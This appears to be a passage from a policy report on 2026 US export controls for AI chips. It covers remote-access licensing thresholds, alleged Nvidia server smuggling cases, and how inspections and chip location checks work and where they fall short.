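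The rule covers access that is "direct or indirect", and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so using an intermediary does not remove the need for a licence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. A supplier that knew of such an arrangement would need a licence if the volume was large enough, even if its only contract was with Speedmatrix. The word "for" probably also covers a contractor that trains a model for a Chinese client and hands over only the finished model.

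BIS requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This duty is broader than the licence requirement. A Singaporean customer with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder doesn't usually have a Chinese ultimate parent, but the data centre still has to identify the shareholder and consider whether that shareholder controls the customer. It can't settle this with the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent test, because section 744.24 depends on the ultimate parent.

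Exporters can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual exemption for foreign-made items with little American content doesn't apply to anyone who knows the chips inside are going to a prohibited use.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees, because it considers them less of a threat. This could help ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But a cluster that ranks videos can often train a language model too, and a provider that supplies only space and electricity may not be able to tell which its tenant is doing. Any provider that relies on the exemption will need some way to check.

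Officials review applications under 744.24 case by case, but a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary that wants to buy accelerators faces a presumption of denial. So on paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a thousand H200s in Malaysia than of buying them there through a subsidiary.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that the rule also leaves a gap for data centres in the United States. A Chinese company can lawfully build one there and use it from abroad, because delivering a chip within the United States is not an export. American investigators can at least reach such a data centre without asking a foreign government for help.

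### Twelve million TPP in chips

Aggregate TPP is the combined score of the chips that serve the customers in question:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip

An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, would exceed 12,000,000. The 300 servers that the engineers' employer rented in Malaysia would total more than three times the limit if each held eight H100s.

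Fewer Blackwell chips are needed to reach the threshold because each is more powerful. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (2,250 × 16), so it takes 334 B200s to cross the threshold. The chips in the GB200 racks that Indosat bought are slightly faster, with a TPP of about 40,000 each, or 2.88 million for a rack of 72. It takes five of these racks to cross the threshold. Indosat's 32 racks total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold.

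A chip's score is usually about the same in every number format, but the newer GB300 is an exception because Nvidia made it much faster mainly for 4-bit numbers. It performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. BIS uses the format with the highest score, so the GB300 scores 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, and it takes only about 200 of these chips to reach the threshold.

The table shows how dividing up customers or sites changes the result.

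| Arrangement | TPP serving Chinese companies | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese tenant with 700 H100s | 11.1 million | No |
| One Chinese tenant with 800 H100s | 12.6 million | Yes |
| One Chinese tenant with 400 B200s | 14.4 million | Yes |
| A Chinese tenant and a German one, each with 500 H100s | 7.9 million | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese tenants at one site, each with 500 H100s | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million together | Probably yes |
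| One Chinese tenant with 500 H100s at each of two unconnected sites | 7.9 million per site | No |
| The same tenant, with the two sites linked | 15.8 million | Yes |

The case of the two unrelated tenants is the hardest, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and computing power for "companies" in another. The word "aggregate" suggests adding the tenants' computing power together, and a cautious operator will do so.

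Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Splitting a contract between unconnected sites is less useful to a company training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites to allow this would probably make them linked. A company running many small experiments could manage with separate sites.

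Such splitting would be hard at the scale on which Chinese companies now rent. Huxiu cites an estimate that they have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s. Keeping each data centre below the threshold would mean spreading that capacity across more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data centre. That is a fair description of the industry, since 760 H100s need only about a megawatt of power, and Huxiu reports that data centres in Johor alone were using 900 megawatts by 2025. But a cluster just below the threshold could still train a substantial model in a year. It can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, and at 40 percent of that speed it would complete nearly 10^25 operations in that time. Training a model with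 10^26 operations would take it more than ten years.

### The five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of the order's size or whom the data centre serves. The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system, as well as Entity List designations for the companies involved.

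According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, exporters must file monthly reports to use the exemption for recipients with an American head office or ultimate parent. The exemption depends on who receives the chips, not who sells them, so it would not have covered Aivres's sale to Indosat. If Aivres opened its own data centre in Malaysia and its ultimate parent was Chinese, the headquarters rule could still require a licence.

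An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia still has to comply with 744.24. It can receive a thousand B200s there without a licence if they are for its own use or for Malaysian banks, but a supplier that knows Alibaba will rent 400 of them needs a licence.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, the rule's cost and BIS's capacity to enforce it. BIS gives the same general reason for all five countries, an unacceptable risk of diversion, though Brazil is far from the Southeast Asian routes that have drawn most attention. Buyers can also move to a neighbouring country outside the five. The secretary can add countries in response, but only after officials notice the change. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets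 AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### A Malaysian landlord, a Huawei customer and G42

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor has 2,000 H100s, and a Shanghai AI company has rented 1,000 of them since 2025. The tenant has access to 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue the service. If the operator orders another 500 chips, its supplier needs a licence both because the data centre serves a Chinese company above the threshold and because the chips are going to Malaysia. Cutting the Shanghai company back to 700 chips would remove the licence requirements under 744.24 but not the country requirement. A data centre in Malaysia with no American parent would need a licence for new chips even if it had no Chinese customers.

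The second firm is a South African cloud company that uses Huawei switches and has only African customers. Neither part of the rule applies to it. Section 744.24 is about who gets the computing power, and Huawei gets none by selling a switch. Remote repairs to the network by Huawei engineers should not change that, as long as the engineers cannot run their own work on the accelerators. If the company lets Huawei Cloud resell computing power from 1,000 of its H100s, it is providing computing power to a Chinese company, and its supplier needs a licence for chips going there. If the same company were in Malaysia, its chips would need a licence anyway, and officials could consider its Huawei equipment when deciding the application.

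Despite its licence-free status, G42 now needs a licence to rent more than about 200 GB300s to Chinese companies, which is less than 1 percent of the 35,000 it was allowed to buy in November 2025. The new rule therefore restores much of the control over remote access that officials gave up in July. Unlike the 2024 licence for Microsoft's site in the UAE, however, it does not restrict smaller rentals. Officials are also less likely to learn that G42 has exceeded the threshold, because it no longer reports to them under a licence.

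### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

BIS also used the rule to make claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

The lawyers have good reason for doubt. Wiley reads the 2009 and 2014 opinions as leaving data centres free to give such access, and BIS presents 744.24 as a new control.

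BIS describes 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", and it has an argument for that in some cases. The headquarters rule might already have covered chips that a provider bought specifically for one Chinese tenant, as Indosat did. But that rule is much harder to apply to a provider that bought servers for general use and later found a Chinese customer.

Under General Prohibition 10, a data centre's operator, lenders and maintenance contractors could all face legal trouble for continuing to deal with chips that arrived unlawfully. If the chips arrived lawfully, the operator mainly has to worry about the 90-day deadline.

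BIS says an existing provider that carries on without a licence after that deadline will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than being fined for using the old ones. The cautious wording may reflect the limits of BIS's authority, since the EAR regulate exports and transfers, and continuing to rent out chips may involve neither. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs might decide to take the risk, though it would still depend on American suppliers for spare parts and replacements.

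### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The Biden administration's rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, largely exempting companies in close allied countries and limiting how many chips most other countries could import. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also created new licence exceptions and updated a programme for approving data centres in advance.

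The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) of closed-weight AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The November 2026 rule removed that requirement.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a country such as Kenya would have needed permission for a large cluster even if all its customers were African. It can now buy as many accelerators as it likes for those customers without an American licence, but it needs a licence to buy a large number to rent to Alibaba.

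BIS kept the old rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips under the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can still be subject to the EAR wherever it is going. This supports the Commerce Department's position in the dispute over Megaspeed's listing and removes most of the doubt about whether that listing covers Taiwanese-made accelerators delivered in a country such as Japan.

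### Suppliers and lenders pull back

Nvidia began limiting chip rentals to Chinese customers before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's rental partners faced a quota of at least 51 percent non-Chinese business. If the quota applied to capacity, a data centre with 10,000 B200s could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese tenants, nearly 15 times as many as the new threshold allows without a licence. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November that Nvidia had warned customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

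Suppliers then went further than the rule required. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues attribute the news to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz and add that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in those countries that they cannot ship servers already on order. The rule allows suppliers to apply for licences, and a temporary exemption lets qualifying shipments already on their way arrive by 21 December, but a complete halt is safer for a supplier that does not yet know who its customers' tenants are.

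Banks have reacted similarly. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The projects serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg reported no cancelled deals. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI, but that figure covers AI cloud business rather than loans and combines delays with cancellations. Neither figure measures a permanent loss, since some of these projects may get licences or find other customers.

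Many leases are secret, so it is uncertain how much of the region's industry depends on Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Even an economist who studies the sector cannot identify the tenants of nearly a third of its capacity, so server distributors will also struggle with the new due diligence.

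Operators may be able to replace some of their Chinese tenants. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 was $7.72 an hour at the end of October and later fell 7 percent to $7.19, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were leaving, but a drop this small does not suggest a collapse in demand, and it could have other causes.

### What Chinese developers could lose

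Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. The rented chips matter disproportionately for training, because many are better than what Chinese companies can buy at home.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, seems especially exposed. Huxiu relays a report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That is a worst case, since Moonshot could still use licensed capacity or smaller clusters.

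The evidence about its rival Z.AI is less clear. The company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, but one of the newspaper's sources partly blamed American developers' measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The delay so far should therefore not be treated as an effect of the rule. Alibaba has been more cautious in public, saying that the rule could affect some of its overseas data-centre plans and that it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

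Chinese developers can move more work to domestic chips. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek used about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs for the later stages of training V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. But Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100. Huawei and Cambricon also have to compete with phone and car companies for SMIC's limited capacity. The rule could slow Chinese developers in the next year or two while giving Huawei more customers.

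SemiAnalysis expects some developers to train models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would free up chips in China only to the extent that the foreign capacity is licensed or below the threshold, because BIS wrote section 744.24 to cover both training and running advanced models.

### Changes still to come

BIS had not published an amendment to the rule by early December 2026. It issued the rule without first asking for comments and is accepting them until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing providers. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up linked sites to be among the main issues for industry. The administration could also give up the rule in negotiations with China. Garcia Herrero thinks the rule's future depends on talks between the two countries before their trade truce expires on 10 January, and the administration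 has already traded away one export control, the Affiliates Rule, for Chinese rare earths.

Congress could give the control a firmer legal basis by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even when the data centre already has all the chips it needs.

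## Finding out where the chips are: evidence, inspections and their limits

Export rules work only if somebody notices when chips are diverted. The strongest evidence comes from criminal cases, because prosecutors have to identify a buyer, a route and a sum of money, and the defendant can dispute all three in court. Few of the cases from 2025 and 2026 have gone to trial, so most of their details are still allegations.

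### Earthmade and the dummy servers

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small server reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled to China at more than $300 million. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore, using false papers that named permissible end users. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. Those payments should have looked odd to anyone who saw the accounts, since the company that will use a server normally pays for it.

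One order shows how slowly such evidence can surface. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur, with a packing list stating that the chips could not go to China without a licence. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that by March an alleged co-conspirator had emailed a Malaysian official to say the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The arrest came two and a half years later.

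The largest case involves people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the original charges, from March 2026, against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use, and that Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March, prosecutors put a figure on the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, though press accounts often treat the whole $2.5 billion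 as diverted.

Before Super Micro's compliance staff checked Company-1's storage sites in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The staff counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the dummies, and a surveillance camera recorded them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection and do not say whether it succeeded.

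Sun has since pleaded guilty and agreed to give evidence if prosecutors ask, which makes this account better supported than an ordinary indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is a fugitive.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. The charge against him is the first public one to link diverted servers to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS had listed two weeks earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors say one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US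 indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is also a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed as a customer since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Such a block does not stop orders placed under another name. The article may also help answer the long-standing question of who owns Megaspeed, since a person familiar with the case told Reuters that the "Owner-1" in the indictment is Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive.

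### Who the buyers were on paper

Several smaller cases involve more obscure buyers. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Their buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, they shipped 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips and tried to ship 50 of the newer H200s. In Houston, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in that investigation, and the U.S. Department of Justice said it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. In Los Angeles, the U.S. Department of Justice's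 *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes exports worth tens of millions of dollars, which allegedly went through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.

In one case the seller's checks seem to have worked. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three men used the names of Thai companies in October 2023 to order 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million. One of the men signed certifications that the servers were not for China, and by January 2024 he had paid more than $20 million. But a compliance review raised concerns about another man's ties, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*, and the purchase had apparently collapsed by February. The Daily Signal reports that the authorities were tipped off by Nvidia and Super Micro, whose co-founder prosecutors accuse of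 the largest scheme.

By November 2026, Singapore had charged five people over servers that local companies bought from American suppliers. The fifth faces 41 charges over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

| Case | Buyer or shipper on paper | Alleged amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Unnamed Southeast Asian company | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
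| Earthmade | Permissible end users outside China; Earthmade is a reseller | More than $300 million | Owner arrested |
| Thailand | Thai companies | $170 million, apparently never completed | Three charged |
| Houston | Houston company | More than $50 million in products and cash seized | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Los Angeles | Freight forwarders | Tens of millions of dollars | Two charged |
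| Florida | Property company | About $3.9 million | Four charged |
| Singapore | Singaporean companies | 917 servers in the latest charges | Five people and at least four companies charged |

The public charges in the seven cases never describe the nominal buyer as an open partner of Huawei or another blacklisted company. At least four cases involved resellers, trading companies or freight forwarders little known outside the trade. The Super Micro case comes closest to the worry about business partners, because prosecutors say Shao's company was affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. But he allegedly used his companies to hide the link.

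Seven cases are not a fair sample, though. American prosecutors find it easiest to charge people who live in the United States, so their cases will tend to involve resellers in California rather than state-backed companies in Asia. A large company with well-known Chinese ties also had less need to smuggle, since until November 2026 it could usually rent out its chips to Chinese customers lawfully. And suppliers may have watched openly connected buyers closely enough to deter smuggling. The cases show that obscure buyers are a channel for diversion, but they are much weaker evidence that buyers with well-known Chinese ties are safe.

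### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled to China. In the best-known estimate, published in June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median deserves little weight on its own.

The Financial Times took a different approach in July 2025, using sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, an engineering paper on tracking chips, still cite that figure as a measure of the problem. A sum of money can be turned into a rough number of chips:

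chips = total value of the servers ÷ value of a server per chip it holds

Earthmade's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each held the usual eight. The Blackwell racks that Indosat bought in Indonesia cost about $43,000 per chip. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 23,000 and 28,000 chips, and a year at the same pace would bring in roughly 100,000. That is the same order of magnitude as the think tank's median. However, the two figures cover different years, and black-market prices were probably higher, which would mean fewer chips.

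If the allegations are true, the criminal cases give a lower bound on the number of diverted chips, because prosecutors can count only what they have found. The $510 million in the Super Micro case and the $300 million in the Earthmade case together correspond to about 19,000 to 23,000 chips. Adding more cases to this total could count some servers twice, because cases in different countries may involve the same servers. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in one shipment entered China, according to EconoTimes.

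Even the higher estimates of smuggled chips are well below the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies reportedly use remotely. If that figure is even roughly right, smuggling has been a smaller problem than remote use, though it is harder for the US government to cut off China's access to smuggled chips because there is no lease to cancel.

Nvidia has consistently played the problem down. It told the Financial Times that data centres built from smuggled parts make no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia services only authorised products. This argument has some merit for a large cluster, which needs constant repairs. It is less convincing for a few hundred servers, and buyers who pay above the official price evidently disagree. In early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.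 The new indictment followed within a week. Huang's statement may still be true, since Nvidia does not see every resale of its chips. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has delayed a quarterly report to investors while it examines possible export control violations.

### What a seller has to check

Nvidia often does not know who ends up with its chips. It sells some directly, some through server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, and some through a few large distributors, which supply a diffuse network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have knowledge, which the export regulations define broadly, that the reseller means to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is also liable for diversion, because American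 law still applies to the chips abroad. BIS can fine the reseller from Washington, but jailing its owner requires an indictment and extradition.

Sellers must therefore look for red flags and inquire into any they find. BIS forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. In May 2025 it issued a list of red flags for AI chips. They include customers who had bought no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and data-centre operators who cannot confirm they have the power and cooling to run what they have ordered. Red Flag 29, on listed shareholders, came later, and the November 2026 rule added a duty to examine customers' Chinese ownership.

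These checks detect some frauds more easily than others. Anyone who compared Janford Realtor's order with its line of business would have asked why an estate agent needed data-centre chips. Company-1 is harder to detect because cloud companies normally buy servers, and because senior people at the manufacturer allegedly helped it prepare false papers.

A tie to Huawei is among the easiest things to find out about a customer. Telecoms companies announce their equipment contracts, Huawei advertises its partners, and engineers can see whose switches are in the rack. But whether a red flag is useful depends on how much more common it is among diverters than among honest buyers:

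odds of diversion after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of diverters with the sign ÷ share of honest buyers with it)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of buyers in some region intend to divert their chips. If 60 percent of those buyers and 40 percent of the honest ones have a visible Huawei tie, finding the tie raises the probability that a buyer intends to divert from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. If half of the diverters but only 2 percent of honest buyers have a data centre without enough electricity to run the chips they ordered, finding that problem raises the probability from 1 percent to about 20 percent. The real shares are unknown, but Huawei equipment is so common in parts of Asia, Africa and the Gulf that a tie to it can't be much more common among diverters there than among honest buyers. It could even be less common among diverters, because someone who sets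 up a company to smuggle chips can easily avoid buying Huawei switches.

A tie to Huawei is poor evidence of what the buyer intends, but it can still be a good reason to ask further questions, such as whether Huawei's engineers will have access to the servers.

Better software could help sellers find the ties that buyers hide. Avellar and Grunewald report that most exporters check customers largely by collecting documents from them. They recommend platforms that search corporate filings for concealed links to restricted companies, and rate such checks as moderately effective. Because the checks happen before the sale, they can't detect whether a customer changes its plans afterwards.

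### What an inspector can see

In an end-use check on AI chips, officials compare the serial numbers on the buyer's servers with a list. The inspectors do not have to read every label. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the buyer cannot predict which ones the inspectors will ask for, the chance of catching at least one gap in a sample of *n* is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

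If a tenth of the servers are missing, inspectors who ask to see 30 of them have a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If more than half are missing, as in the alleged Taiwanese shipment, asking to see five would nearly always be enough. Small thefts are harder to detect. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft.

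The mathematics works only if each label belongs to a working machine. Dummy servers defeat it, since inspectors would find every serial number on the list. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the credentials of whoever receives them (Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant) and confirm that the equipment runs. The best test is to power up a chip and have it prove its identity with the secret key stored inside it, which a replica does not have. That takes longer than reading a label, and a buyer can object that the servers are still boxed and awaiting installation. Inspectors who accept that answer should at least come back once the servers are running.

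Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips a company still has. Export filings record what the company has received over time, and BIS does not generally require companies to keep a current inventory. Without that list, inspectors may be unable to tell whether a half-empty hall is suspicious, although they would notice if a site could not hold the number of chips shipped there.

Staffing is a bigger constraint. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its annual budget was then roughly $190 million, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough, partly because the bureau's technology is also outdated. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but recommend reserving them for high-risk exports.

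American officers also have no police powers in Johor or Jakarta. They need the host government's agreement and usually need the company to let them in. Singaporean officers went with them to Megaspeed in 2025. Under a 2022 policy, BIS can put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the host government obstructs a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a smuggler could move a warehouse full of servers many times in those four months.

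BIS could hire outside auditors. An accredited auditor could visit far more sites than one officer can, although no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, BIS would have to watch for the usual conflict of interest, since an auditor that finds too much loses its client. Video inspections are another way to save money. The auditor tells staff on site to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes the video harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video inspections below visits, because a company with good AI tools could generate a convincing live feed.

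### What Singapore and Malaysia can enforce

Most of these routes run through Southeast Asia, so local police are often better placed than BIS to find the chips, but they enforce their own countries' laws. Singapore controls the strategic goods on its own list, which follows multilateral agreements. Its government has stated that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, which include the American thresholds for AI chips.

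Singaporean prosecutors have therefore brought charges over an alleged lie rather than over the shipment itself. According to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, Dell and Super Micro servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went to companies in Singapore, which exported them to Malaysia. The charge is fraud by false representation, for allegedly deceiving the supplier about who would end up with the servers, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the servers reached China or even that they contained a controlled chip. In July 2026 they also charged four companies, and by then the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million. According to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, one defendant faces money-laundering charges for allegedly using more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy a house, which gives some idea of how profitable the trade can be.

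This approach works well against false end-user paperwork, which appears in nearly every American case too. It does not work if the supplier never asked about the end user, or if the buyer told the truth, as when a Singaporean company openly buys servers to rent to a customer in Shanghai.

Malaysia has gone further in its formal rules. In July 2025 its trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, under a strategic trade law from 2010. Another shipment like that of Earthmade's 27 servers through Kuala Lumpur would now need a Malaysian permit as well as an American licence. The rule covers only the movement of chips, so servers that stay in Johor do not need a permit, even if they serve customers in China. Enforcement also depends on customs officers finding controlled chips among the very large volume of electronics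 that passes through the country's ports, which false labels make harder.

### Asking the chip where it is

Location checks would rely on the chips themselves. Each advanced chip contains a unique secret key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

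maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometres between the chip and the landmark. A chip that responds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

Real networks are slower and less regular than fibre. If the verifier wants chips at their declared locations to pass, it has to accept their slowest normal replies, and a smuggler with a fast private line can use that allowance to keep a chip farther away undetected. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate this hidden distance as the speed of light in fibre multiplied by half the gap between the slowest reply the verifier accepts and the fastest reply from a chip at its declared location. In their simulation of an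 ordinary 5G mobile network, the gap was 39 milliseconds, which is enough to hide 3,900 kilometres of fibre and would make the check useless for most of Southeast Asia. A specialised 5G service cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. That would be good enough in Malaysia but not in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border.

Their own proposal would control whether chips run as well as locate them. It would build a 5G radio into the chip's package, along with a lock that lets the chip work only while it holds a short-lived permission. A chip that failed the check would stop computing until it passed again. The design exists only in simulation, with one chip per base station, and it could not be added to the millions of chips already sold.

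The simpler version is much closer to use. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own software, which is due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. That is trivial for a company with Nvidia's revenue, so cost is a poor objection. But Nvidia's software is voluntary, and a smuggler would switch it off. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that whoever operates the servers can disable an agent of that kind.

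Location checks also can't locate chips in transit. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China before Company-1 had installed them anywhere, so landmarks would have received no reply, rather than a reply from the wrong place. The missing replies would be useful evidence if BIS had a register of chips and a date by which each had to report, because thousands of chips failing to report at one customer would be hard to explain. The dummy servers could not have replied in place of the real ones, because a replica cannot sign a message.

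Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia publicly rejected back doors and kill switches in August 2025, arguing that any built-in way to disable a chip also gives hackers a way in. That argument applies strongly to the locking radio but only weakly to a signed reply, which gives nobody control of the chip. Nvidia still has commercial reasons to worry about how customers see it. A few days before Nvidia's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown features in a chip it sold in China. Landmark servers could also be attacked, and anyone who took one over could forge its measurements.

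### Recalling chips at random

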